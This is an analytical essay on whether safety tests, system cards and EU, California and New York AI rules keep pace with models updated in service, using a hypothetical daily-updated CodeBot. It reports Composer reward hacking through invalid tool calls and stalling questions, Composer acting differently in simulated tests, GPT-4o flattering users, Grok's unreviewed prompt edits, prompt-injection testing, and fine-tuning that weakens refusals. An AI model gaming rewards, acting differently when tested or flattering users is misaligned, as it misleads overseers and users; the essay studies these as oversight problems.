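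Even when a classifier reads only text, the total risk still depends on how often the model refuses. On a set of cyber jailbreak tests, OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%. If a hypothetical classifier stopped 90% of the requests that the model failed to refuse, 0.85% of the attacks would succeed with Astra (8.5% × 0.1) and 4.1% with Sol (41% × 0.1), nearly five times as many. Real classifiers may do better or worse, and ordinary users rarely send such attacks. But if a series of updates lowered Astra's refusal rate back to Sol's level, the approval would greatly underestimate the remaining risk, even though its figures for the classifier would still be right.

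Another test on Astra's card nearly separates the effects of the two kinds of safeguard. OpenAI gave its models office tasks in email, messaging, sales and similar software, and counted how often they did something harmful that nobody had asked for, such as disclosing data or making an unauthorised payment. It then repeated the tasks with a confirmation policy, which is written instructions on when to stop and ask the user. The policy cut Sol's rate from 18.8% to 8.0%. Astra's rate was 3.4% without the policy and 3.0% with it, so nearly all of Astra's advantage over Sol came from its weights. If later fine-tuning made Astra behave like Sol, its rate under the same policy might be closer to Sol's 8%.

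### Which approvals rest on the weights

OpenAI's approval of Astra covered the risk of people misusing the model for cyberattacks and the risk of the model taking harmful actions that nobody had authorised. OpenAI countered misuse with trained refusals, classifiers and later detection of abuse. At first it also limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. It put more work into the model itself than it had for GPT-5.6, when it concentrated on external classifiers. A separate system flags high-risk accounts, but their stricter treatment also relies partly on the weights, because OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more when an account is flagged.

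The approval depends more on the model's weights for protection against unauthorised actions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) called alignment "the primary lever" and monitoring an additional layer. Two days earlier, the company had written that its monitors "cannot replace good alignment" as models become more capable. OpenAI still devotes substantial computing to monitoring. For internal training and evaluation, it estimated the amount at roughly 20% of what the monitored activity uses. But an update that made Astra less well aligned would weaken OpenAI's primary safeguard.

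OpenAI now partly addresses this problem for internal use with alignment tests that can block an Astra model, followed by a period of restricted use before employees generally can use it as a coding agent. This approval is based on the model's behaviour, and a company could repeat it for every checkpoint if the tests were quick enough.

Google DeepMind allows similar evidence. Staff may cite a model's refusal rate and resistance to jailbreaks to show that it is safe from misuse. At the company's lower threshold for misalignment, they can accept the risk without any external safeguard if the model is very unlikely to have the tendencies that would make it dangerous. Google DeepMind recognises elsewhere that changing the weights can remove trained-in safeguards, and it gives this as a reason to protect the weights from unauthorised modification. An authorised update also changes the weights,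 and experiments have found that even well-meant fine-tuning can weaken refusals.

Anthropic's protections against biological weapons should last better when a model changes. The company commits to keeping its classifiers at least as robust as the first generation and to controlling which trusted users may bypass them. It can keep both protections when it changes a model's weights, but it still has to check that the classifiers work on the new model's answers. For sabotage by the model itself, Anthropic suggests evidence that includes limits on what models can do and signs that they have no tendency to deceive, both of which depend on the weights. It also suggests code review and monitoring, which don't depend on the weights.

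Many models get approval without special safeguards because they are not capable enough to need them. Google DeepMind accepts the risk of any model that has reached none of its thresholds. A limit on ability is also a property of the weights, and an update meant to make CodeBot better at its job works against that limit.

### System cards record a snapshot

Outsiders learn about these approvals mainly from system cards. For "major deployments", OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its tests, the results and its reasons for going ahead. If the model is above the High threshold, OpenAI adds information about safeguards. Astra's card summarizes the internal Safeguards Report but omits details that could help attackers.

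Much of the card concerns behaviour stored in the weights. For its tests of harmful requests, jailbreaks and attempts to get round restrictions, OpenAI left out the filters and monitors used with Astra in service. It did the same for its GPT-5.5 Instant card in 2026, to make sure that the model's underlying behaviour was good enough. Testing this way is more demanding, and it means that the published scores measure the part of the system that a change of weights is most likely to alter.

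The same is true of a forecast in OpenAI's card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, also from 2026. OpenAI used the kinds of conversations people had with GPT-5.2 Thinking to estimate that 99.9534% of the new model's outputs would comply with the company's harassment policy, before counting any external filters. The estimate holds if people keep making similar requests and the model keeps answering the same way.

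It is harder to tell which checkpoint the figures describe. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, tested what the card calls a "safeguards-enabled checkpoint" of Astra with 1,810 attacks that hid instructions in material the model was working on. The estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for Sol. The wording suggests that OpenAI had other checkpoints without those safeguards. The card's tables on health and office work label the model only as GPT-6 Astra, with no date or checkpoint number, so the tables alone do not establish that the tested weights are the ones OpenAI released.

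OpenAI's comparisons with older models show that system cards can become outdated. Astra's card says that its scores for earlier models may come from later versions of those models, and so may differ from the scores published at launch. The GPT-5.5 Instant card has a similar note, as did the earlier GPT-5 card about the older model o3. OpenAI evidently changes some models after launch without renaming them, then retests them when it needs a comparison. A customer who wants to know how a current version of Sol behaves may find more recent scores in Astra's card than in Sol's. Changes to the model don't explain every difference, because OpenAI also revises its tests and graders, and scores vary a little from run to run.

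OpenAI did revise Astra's card after publishing it on 3 September 2026. The change log has six entries for that month:

- On 9 September OpenAI clarified what its alignment tests could and could not establish, and rewrote a section on models that reason about how testers will grade them.
- On 22 September it corrected health scores that a misconfigured test had distorted, added an appendix on two further models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and noted that it had updated some alignment tests and run Astra on the new versions.
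- On 29 September it added an appendix on dots, always-on agents that run on Astra.

This is good record-keeping. The last entry documents a change to the model's surroundings as well as corrections to old results, but none of the six entries reports a change to Astra's weights. Either OpenAI had not changed the weights, or it did not consider the change a reason to revise the card.

Sometimes a company publishes a supplement to an older card instead. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) covers GPT-5.2 and describes the company's overall approach to safety as largely the same as for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. As with the Safeguards Report, the same approach can produce different results when the model changes.

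Work on a successor can be under way before a model's system card comes out. OpenAI had held back some large training runs for future versions of Astra and restarted its large frontier run on 28 August, six days before the launch. According to the essay *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, version 6.1 already existed while people were discussing Astra's card, and most of its training could take as little as a week.

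### When does a model need a card of its own?

In 2025, OpenAI and Google each released a prominent model without a card at launch. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April and said it would not get a separate system card because it was not a frontier model. The next day, the company published the edition of its Preparedness Framework that promises disclosure for "major deployments" but does not define the term. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March and published a model card about three weeks later. It said the card was delayed because the release was experimental.

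OpenAI argued that GPT-4.1 was not advanced enough to need its own system card, and Google argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro had not yet had its full release. Both arguments have some merit, since a card for every minor experiment would not be useful. But the public could already use both models, and each developer alone decided what counted as "frontier" or "experimental".

Google DeepMind's current framework would make the second argument harder to use for testing. It lets the company skip a full capability assessment for low-risk external deployments, but defines these as small, private releases to particular groups, so a public preview would not qualify, whatever its label. The framework contains no matching commitment to publish a model card. Its disclosure section mainly covers informing governments of serious unmitigated risks. Google DeepMind publishes full results in safety reports on its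 website and summarises them in model cards.

A later dispute was over whether one system card could cover two products. In *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, Mahajan objected that OpenAI had released GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March 2026 with a card only for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Mahajan thought Pro was probably the best model in the world for many tasks relevant to catastrophic risk, including biological research and cyberattacks, and knew of no safety tests of it. The same gap had existed for Pro models since at least o3-pro.

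In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI treated the Pro version, like o3-pro, as the same model given more computing power. No new card is due if "model" means a set of weights, but if it means the product people use, the extra computing power can matter a great deal, because a model that makes many attempts and keeps the best may succeed where a single attempt fails.

OpenAI's own testing rules call for the highest-capability settings and the best available scaffolding, so the tests of GPT-5.4 Thinking should have approximated what Pro could do. If OpenAI followed the rules, it could have answered the objection by publishing a Pro score in the existing card. Mahajan's evidence shows that the public had no such score, but not that OpenAI never ran the test.

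CodeBot's developer could use any of these explanations. It could describe each four-hourly update as too small to be a frontier model, or keep the whole service in preview. Under Google DeepMind's definition, it could call all 1,100 checkpoints one model because they come from the same original training run. The 1 January system card would then still be current in July, although its test scores would be for weights that were replaced after four hours.

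## What do laws require when a released model is updated?

The European Union and California have laws that cover the most capable AI models, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. These laws settle some questions that a voluntary policy leaves to the developer, such as whether an updated model is still the same model, but they let the developer decide others.

To see which, suppose CodeBot's developer now updates it once a day under the same name. The company launched CodeBot on 1 January 2027 after a full round of tests, and by 1 July the weights have changed 181 times. Training took 3 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The company earns well over $500 million a year and sells CodeBot in Europe, California and New York.

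### In Europe, CodeBot stays the same model

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that carry "systemic risk", roughly a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the Act presumes such a risk once training has taken more than 10²⁵ operations. CodeBot's training took well over that, so its developer must evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights.

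The Commission treats any changes the original developer makes to a model after its large pre-training run as part of that model's lifecycle. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's summary, describes this later development, including fine-tuning after the model has gone on sale, as "never a new model". According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, the developer's duties run from the start of pre-training through any changes after launch.

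Under European law, then, the CodeBot of 1 July is the same model that went on sale on 1 January, so its developer cannot avoid a duty by renaming it. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* defines "placing on the market" as a model's first availability in the EU, so this happens only once. A duty tied to that moment applies to CodeBot only in January, and any later duties depend on the rules for updates.

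The Commission has a numerical test for when a modified model counts as new, but it applies only to companies other than the original developer. A customer that modifies CodeBot becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, here 10²⁶ operations. The customer then has to document only its own changes and the new training data. CodeBot's developer could use the same amount of compute on daily updates and still have the same model. The test helps to decide which company is responsible for a model, but it doesn't measure how much the model has changed since evaluators tested it.

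Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into line with the Act. Under a literal reading of the Commission's guidelines, an assistant launched in July 2025 and retrained every day since would keep the 2027 deadline, because it has never become a new model. But the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission also expects to assess individual cases on their facts.

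### Two levels of testing

Most of the detail on updates is in the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which sets out how a developer can meet the Act's duties on safety and security. Signing the Code doesn't prove compliance, and a developer may comply another way if it can show that its method is adequate. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers that breach the Act.

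Measure 1.2 of the Code establishes two levels of testing. At the lower level, the developer runs "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated tests, throughout the model's life. It chooses the trigger points for these tests and has to describe and justify them in its own framework. The Code suggests six ways to define a trigger, which CodeBot's developer might use as follows:

- **Time:** test every Friday.
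- **Training compute:** test whenever the updates have used another 1% of the original compute.
- **Development stage:** test at the end of each fine-tuning run.
- **User access:** test before opening CodeBot to a new group of customers.
- **Inference compute:** test before letting CodeBot think for longer about each answer.
- **Affordances:** test before giving CodeBot a new tool or access to another system.

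The triggers based on time and training compute suit CodeBot best, because they work without a release or a finished version. A compute trigger also adds small updates together. A signatory has to run some tests of this kind on a model that changes every day. The Code's only standard for the interval is that it be "appropriate", and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, would have to judge whether a particular interval meets it.

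The higher level is a full assessment, in which the developer identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and starts again. It must do this before the model goes on the market and again whenever certain conditions in Measure 7.6 apply, although it can reuse any earlier work that still holds.

A full assessment is too slow to repeat for each update. For most risks and methods, Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for evaluators to design, run and analyse their tests. CodeBot would change 28 times in those four weeks. The lighter tests can be much faster because they don't have to meet the Code's quality standards for full evaluations, but this also makes a good result from them weaker evidence.

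### When a Model Report goes out of date

Before launch, a signatory prepares a Model Report for the AI Office. It explains why the model's risks are acceptable and lists foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would fail. Under Measure 7.6, the developer must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" the explanation. The examples include:

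- one of the listed conditions has come true;
- the model's capabilities, propensities (what it tends to do) or affordances have changed materially, or will;
- people are using the model, or building it into other systems, in materially different ways;
- the model or a similar one has been involved in a serious incident or a near miss;
- new findings suggest that the original assessment was materially wrong.

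Google DeepMind's framework and the Code both use material change as the test for assessing a model again, but the Code covers changes in propensities as well as gains in capability. Both also use the word "model" ambiguously. In the Code, it generally means all the versions that together create the risk, but it means a single version in comparisons between models.

The Code handles gradual change fairly well, because the developer has to ask whether its original explanation still holds. Suppose CodeBot completes 20% of a set of hacking tasks in January and gains 0.1 percentage points a day. Nobody would call any single update material, but by 1 July CodeBot completes about 38% of the tasks, and an explanation that relied on the January figure may no longer hold.

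Normally the developer should finish the new report within "a reasonable amount of time" after learning of the problem. But if a deliberate change to the model triggered the update and the developer wants to put that change on the market, it has to complete both the full assessment and the new report before users get the change.

For CodeBot, this could mean stopping the daily updates. If a test in April showed that the next checkpoint would break one of the conditions in the Model Report, the developer would have to hold that checkpoint back and keep the previous weights in service for about a month while repeating the assessment. This requirement clearly applies if engineers chose what CodeBot would learn.

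If CodeBot learns directly from its users, it is harder to decide whether the change was deliberate, because the developer meant CodeBot to learn but didn't choose what it learned. If the AI Office treated the change as accidental, people could keep using the altered model while the developer assessed it, so a developer with less control over its updates would get an easier deadline. The Code tells signatories to interpret its terms in light of their purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk, and that counts strongly against treating the change as accidental.

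### The six-month rule and its exceptions

With three exceptions, signatories also have to give the AI Office an updated Model Report at least every six months for any model that is among their most capable on the market. The update has to draw on a full assessment. This requirement applies even if there has been no release or new version. The interval is close to the six-month limit that Anthropic dropped from its policy.

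A developer is exempt if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed since the last report. Unlike the other update rule, this one does not include the word "materially", so CodeBot's developer would struggle to claim the exemption after 181 updates.

It is also exempt if it will put a more capable model on the market in less than a month. A developer that improves CodeBot every day might argue that a more capable model is always less than a month away, so it never has to file a report. Under the Commission's lifecycle approach, this argument fails because a daily update is still the same model, which cannot go on the market for the first time again. But the Code uses "model" to mean a single version when it makes comparisons, which leaves some room for the argument, and the AI Office should close that gap.

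The last exception covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for every systemic risk the developer has identified. CodeBot qualifies only if it has no materially different risk scenarios and no known features that could materially raise the risk. Its scores on relevant quick benchmarks must also be no higher than the reference model's, apart from negligible differences and minor gains that don't materially add to the risk.

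The choice of reference matters most. Unless the reference was on the market before the Code came out, it must have gone through a full assessment, and the AI Office must have its Model Report. CodeBot's developer therefore can't compare each day's version with the untested one from the day before. The natural reference is the version it tested in January. CodeBot is meant to get better at programming, which helps with hacking, so it will probably stop qualifying for this exception before July.

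CodeBot's developer should therefore expect an updated report to be due by about 1 July. To finish in time, it would have to save a checkpoint by early June and test that checkpoint. The report also needs a log of what has changed in the report itself and why. The AI Office gets access within five business days after the company approves the report, though a developer acting in good faith can send an interim report and take up to 15 more business days to finish the full one.

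The AI Office would still have to decide how much detail it wants in a Model Report, which describes the versions on the market and how their risks differ. A list of 181 checkpoints would not be useful. Signatories also have to give some outside evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to a matching version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe. Applied strictly, this requirement would mean providing a new pair of CodeBot versions every day. The Code doesn't specify how old the matching version may be.

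The developer can prepare for some of this in January. Its Model Report has to outline how it intends to develop the model over the next six months, and its decision that the risks are acceptable has to include a safety margin for later gains in capability. The developer could estimate how much CodeBot will improve by July, show that the risk would still be acceptable at that level, and use the lighter tests to check the estimate. But the AI Office does not approve the plan, whereas regulators can accept certain changes in advance under the EU's rules for high-risk systems and US rules for medical devices.

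### California's undefined phrase

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, relies more on publication. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) gives the full text.

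Every such report must include basic information such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions. A "large" developer, with revenue above $500 million, must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A developer can meet these requirements by publishing the information in a system card.

The act does not define "substantially modified", although it defines "deploy", "frontier model" and "property". Instead, a large developer sets its own test for when its models are "substantially modified enough to require disclosures", and must describe that test in the framework it has to publish. The state can penalise the developer for failing to follow its own framework.

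The result depends on what the developer writes in its framework. CodeBot's developer might promise a new report whenever the model's score on hacking tests has risen ten points since the last report. At a tenth of a point a day, a new report would be due after 100 days, in April. If the developer instead defined a substantial modification as a model with a new name, none of the 181 updates would count. A court could still find that the July version was substantially modified, because the act itself requires the report, regardless of the framework. The act does not specify how much weight a court should give to the company's definition.

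Smaller frontier developers must also publish a basic transparency report for a substantially modified model, but they don't have to publish a framework, so nobody has to define "substantially modified" for them.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written shortly before the bill passed, repeats the phrase without explaining it and notes that the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology will annually review only the definitions that determine which models and companies the act covers. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that the act also requires developers to publish and justify any "material modification" to their frameworks but doesn't define that term either. Anthropic used much the same language in its own proposal for transparency rules, which would have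 developers update their system cards if they substantially modify a model.

The missing definition matters more because of the penalties. A large developer can owe up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, under the section reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2026). Suppose CodeBot's developer puts a new modified version into service each day, and a court finds that CodeBot became substantially modified on 1 April but the developer published nothing until 1 July. The court could count one violation or 91, one for each day's version.

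SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. The January system card was accurate when the developer published it, but a court might have to decide whether leaving it on the website in July, under the name of a model that now behaves differently, counts as a misleading statement.

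Updates can bring a model under the act for the first time. GovBuddy's text counts the computing used for the original training run together with any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A model that began with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and used 10²³ a day on updates would pass the 10²⁶ threshold after 100 days in service. It would then be a frontier model, though its developer hadn't released it as one. The developer has to add up the computing, but the act doesn't specify whether the update that crosses the threshold counts as deploying a "new" frontier model.

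### Summaries of internal use

In SB 53, to "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party. If only its developer's staff use CodeBot, the developer doesn't have to publish a transparency report, however much the model changes. But a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a nonpublic summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from the internal use of its frontier models. It must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it proposes in writing.

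This duty works well for a model that changes every day, because it applies on a regular schedule and covers internal use as a whole. But it only requires the developer to summarise "any" assessment it has made, and doesn't set how often it must make one. A developer could therefore send its June summary on time but describe tests from January. The developer's framework must at least explain how it assesses and manages these risks, so if the framework promised monthly tests, the state could enforce that promise.

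A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident whichever version of the model caused it. The developer has 15 days after discovering the incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. If CodeBot deceived its developer to get around the company's monitoring, and this clearly raised the risk of a catastrophe, the developer would have to report it whichever day's weights were responsible. Deception that evaluators set out to provoke is exempt.

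### New York repeats the phrase

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and a heavily amended one on 27 March 2026. The new version closely follows California's law (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*), the day CodeBot launches.

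Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the same duty in New York: a developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new or substantially modified model. The developer's framework again has to cover how it decides that it has modified a model enough to need a report, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. CodeBot's developer can therefore write one definition of a substantial modification for both states, but it can't be sure that both will accept it. New York might require a report for an update that needs none in California.

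The New York act does not cover companies that only host other developers' models or build products on them. A customer that connects CodeBot to a power station's control system might sharply increase the risk, but would not become a frontier developer by doing so. It would still be unclear whether the connection had "substantially modified" CodeBot, since the model's weights would be unchanged. The EU's Code is clearer here because it lists changes in a model's use and integration among the reasons for updating a Model Report.

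### Federal access before a release

The federal government has no comparable statute. On 1 June 2026 the White House issued an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, 2026). The order states that it does not require a licence. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* places the order alongside proposals for a federal law.

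Under such a framework, the government might have had access to CodeBot from 2 December 2026. It is much less clear what would happen after the launch. If each daily update counted as a release and officials took the full 30 days to review it, the developer could still update CodeBot every day, but each checkpoint would be a month old when users got it, and about 30 would be under review at any time. If updates didn't count, officials would see only the January version. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders can't find out which of these it intends.

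The government has also shown that it can act against a model already in service. On 12 June, according to Lawfare, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. This power doesn't depend on an update or a new version, but it gives developers no advance notice of which changes to report.

On 2 June OpenAI proposed a national framework that would build on state laws, including SB 53 and the RAISE Act. If Congress copied their reporting duty unchanged, "substantially modified" would become a national standard without being defined any further.

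### How OpenAI turns the duties into procedure

OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May. The document is both the framework that SB 53 requires and the public summary of the framework that the EU's Code requires. OpenAI also uses one Model Report as both the European report and the Californian transparency report. However, a model may need an updated report in Europe because its risks have changed, and in California because the developer has substantially modified it.

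OpenAI follows the structure of the Code and loosens several of its terms.

| | The EU's Code | OpenAI's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Lighter tests | The developer runs them throughout the model's life, at trigger points it has justified | OpenAI "may from time to time" run them, for example when it releases an updated model or suspects a material change in risk |
| Every six months | The developer provides an updated report, unless it is exempt | OpenAI decides whether to update the report |
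| Exemption for an unchanged model | Capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed | Capabilities have not materially changed |
| Exemption for a coming successor | The developer will market a more capable model in less than a month | OpenAI plans to release one in less than a month |
| Deliberate changes that trigger a new report | Full assessment and report before users get the change | An assessment before the new report, but no deadline tied to the change |

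If by July CodeBot's hacking scores were unchanged but it refused far fewer dangerous requests, it would count as changed under the Code, and its developer would have to submit a report. Under OpenAI's terms, it could qualify for the exemption because its capabilities are the same. The framework's general rule might still apply, since OpenAI promises an update whenever it has reasonable grounds to think that the case for accepting the risks has failed.

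OpenAI's examples of trigger points also depend on events, and OpenAI does not mention testing at fixed intervals or after a set amount of training. One example, "the release of an updated model", could mean all 181 of CodeBot's checkpoints or none of them. The timing of tests matters less for large-scale manipulation, such as influence operations. OpenAI thinks that monitoring after deployment may be a better defence against this risk than testing beforehand, and monitoring covers whichever weights are in use.

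Signatories give the AI Office an unredacted framework, which could contain firmer triggers than the public summary does. If it doesn't, the AI Office would have to decide whether the wording "may from time to time" satisfies a commitment to test throughout a model's life.

California's SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it decides that it has substantially modified a model. OpenAI's framework never defines "substantially modified". The closest passage says that OpenAI may use lighter tests to find out whether a Model Report needs updating, but the detailed rules on when to update a report cover only models subject to the EU's AI Act. California's Attorney General, who enforces SB 53, would have to decide whether the framework describes this well enough.

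## How do models change in service, and do earlier test results still hold?

CodeBot is invented, but Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has run a similar system. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor trained its coding model, Composer, on the reactions of the programmers using it, and put a new checkpoint into service as often as every five hours. OpenAI and xAI have changed their chatbots less often, but in ways that altered their behaviour within days or hours. Laboratory studies have measured how further training affects a model's refusals, but there is much less direct evidence about its effect on dangerous capabilities.

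### Cursor's five-hour loop

Each cycle started from the checkpoint then in service. Cursor's editor recorded how people responded to Composer's work. Cursor collected billions of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) from these sessions and turned the responses into rewards, which are scores for good and bad outcomes. It then adjusted the weights to make highly rewarded behaviour more likely. Before deploying the new checkpoint, it ran automated tests, including its own coding benchmark, CursorBench, to check that nothing had become significantly worse.

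Fast updates are part of the method because this kind of reinforcement learning works best when the training data come from the same model the developer is training. With older data, the model is more likely to overdo a behaviour that has stopped helping. If Cursor had held each checkpoint back for a month of dangerous-capability tests, it would have had to train on data from a month-old model or make only one update a month.

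The cycle may not stay this short. Federico Cassano, Cursor's research lead on Composer 2, said in Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the team was shortening the cycle while it looked for stable settings. He said the team would have to lengthen the cycle again as Composer took on longer tasks and users took longer to react.

Cursor checked the results with an A/B test, which compares versions given to different groups of users. For Composer 1.5, the share of edits that stayed in people's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and delays fell by 10.3%. The product worked modestly better for its users, but these figures don't measure whether Composer wrote more secure code or refused more requests for malware. Jackson and colleagues name no tests for dangerous capabilities among the checks before deployment.

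Composer also learned to score well without doing good work, a problem known as reward hacking. It carries out tasks by calling tools that read files or run commands, and Cursor at first discarded any training example with an invalid call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because it then avoided a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

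In another case, part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it could not be penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed through monitoring that Composer was editing less and less, and changed the reward. Live training encouraged both habits, so tests of the checkpoint Cursor first released might have missed them.

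Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training but is less likely to go unnoticed. In a simulation, a model that exploits the reward just gets a higher score. Real users want their work done, and their reactions when it isn't help engineers find the fault. This is a good argument about failures that users notice and dislike, but in cases of misuse, user reactions can reinforce the harmful behavior instead of exposing it. A criminal who asks for attack code and gets it will not complain, so unless Cursor filtered such sessions out, they would have counted as successes.

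Cassano also said that Composer could sometimes distinguish simulated environments from real ones, and that it behaved differently in the two. Evaluators usually test dangerous capabilities in simulated environments, so their results may not quite describe the model in service, even if its weights haven't changed since the test.

### GPT-4o becomes a flatterer

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began replacing the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT without changing the model's name. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail how the update came to be released.

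OpenAI builds such updates by testing many small adjustments separately and combining the promising ones. This update was meant to make better use of feedback, memory and fresher data, and it added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

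OpenAI's review before launch was much broader than Cursor's. Results on its standard tests were generally good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style. None of the tests required for deployment measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the good results more weight than the testers' unease and launched the new version.

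OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April and knew by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. A service updated every five hours could have gone through about nine more checkpoints between Friday and Sunday night. OpenAI also had an obvious version to go back to. If CodeBot became slightly more flattering with each of 50 updates, its developer would have to decide how many of them to undo.

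The episode is good evidence that users can approve of a change that makes a model worse, and that changes that pass tests individually can cause problems when combined. It gives no sign that GPT-4o became more dangerous in the sense safety frameworks use. OpenAI checks "potentially frontier models" for help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, but does not mention doing so for this update. Because those tests exist, running them would make a gain in hacking ability easier to catch than sycophancy was.

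OpenAI promised afterwards to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, and said it would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. It concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch", a principle that would be hard to follow for a service that launches something every few hours.

### Grok and its instructions

Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI ran on the social network X, changed its behaviour at least three times in 2025, in February, May and July. xAI traced these changes to Grok's instructions. The Decoder (2025) reports that someone altered Grok's system prompt in the early hours of 14 May. Grok then started making statements about alleged violence against white people in South Africa.

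xAI blamed an unauthorised modification, as it had in February. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, whoever edited the prompt had got round the company's review process. xAI promised to publish its prompts, to stop employees from changing them without review, and to set up a team that would watch at all hours for incidents its automated systems missed.

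At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025, xAI updated code outside the Grok model that supplied the model with its input. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that the update brought back old instructions on how to interpret users' posts. For 16 hours, Grok was easily swayed by posts on X, including extremist ones. It praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". In an apology quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), xAI described the cause as "independent of the underlying language model".

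If xAI's explanation is right, any test results for Grok's weights were as accurate on 8 July as on 6 July, but they didn't show how Grok would behave on X. A review of prompt edits, xAI's remedy in May, might not have caught a code change that restored old instructions. Users have pushed chatbots in this direction before. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that in 2016 Twitter users baited Microsoft's chatbot Tay into praising Hitler in less than 24 hours, and Microsoft took it down.

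The Grok episodes concern what the model was willing to say, and nobody has suggested that they made it more skilled. New instructions can also bring out a skill already in the weights, but if the developer tested with good prompts and tools, the model should not perform much better than it did in those tests.

### Ordinary training and refusals

Companies' accounts of their own incidents rarely isolate a single cause. Researchers can do this more easily with models whose weights are public, by training a model on harmless material and giving it the same harmful requests before and after.

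*Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports that training two small models, Llama 2 and Mistral, on maths problems, on judging the sentiment of sentences, or on code made them comply with more harmful requests. *RefusalGuard* (2026) found the same after training two other small models on maths. The loss of safety was substantial, though less extreme than after training on harmful material.

Those results concern a single round of training, whereas CodeBot goes through hundreds. *SafeAnchor* (2026) argues that the damage should compound over successive rounds. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) tested a similar idea directly in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*. They trained Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on completing code, summarising German texts and answering science questions, one task after another, with 5,000 examples of each. They tried all six orders. After each round they gave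 the models 240 harmful requests, and a separate model judged whether the answers were harmful.

Every order left both models less safe than at the start. On average, harmful compliance rose from 5.8% to 33.5% for Llama and from 52.1% to 68.7% for Mistral. Three rounds of training on code alone, the closest match to CodeBot, raised harmful compliance by 22.9 percentage points for Llama and 17.5 for Mistral.

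The effect of an update depended heavily on which updates came before it. Training Llama on the science questions first raised harmful compliance by only 4.6 points. Training it on them last added 13 or 22 points, depending on the order of the two earlier updates. A developer who tested the science update only on the original model would have badly underestimated its effect after the other two. OpenAI had a similar experience with GPT-4o, whose improvements had been tested separately.

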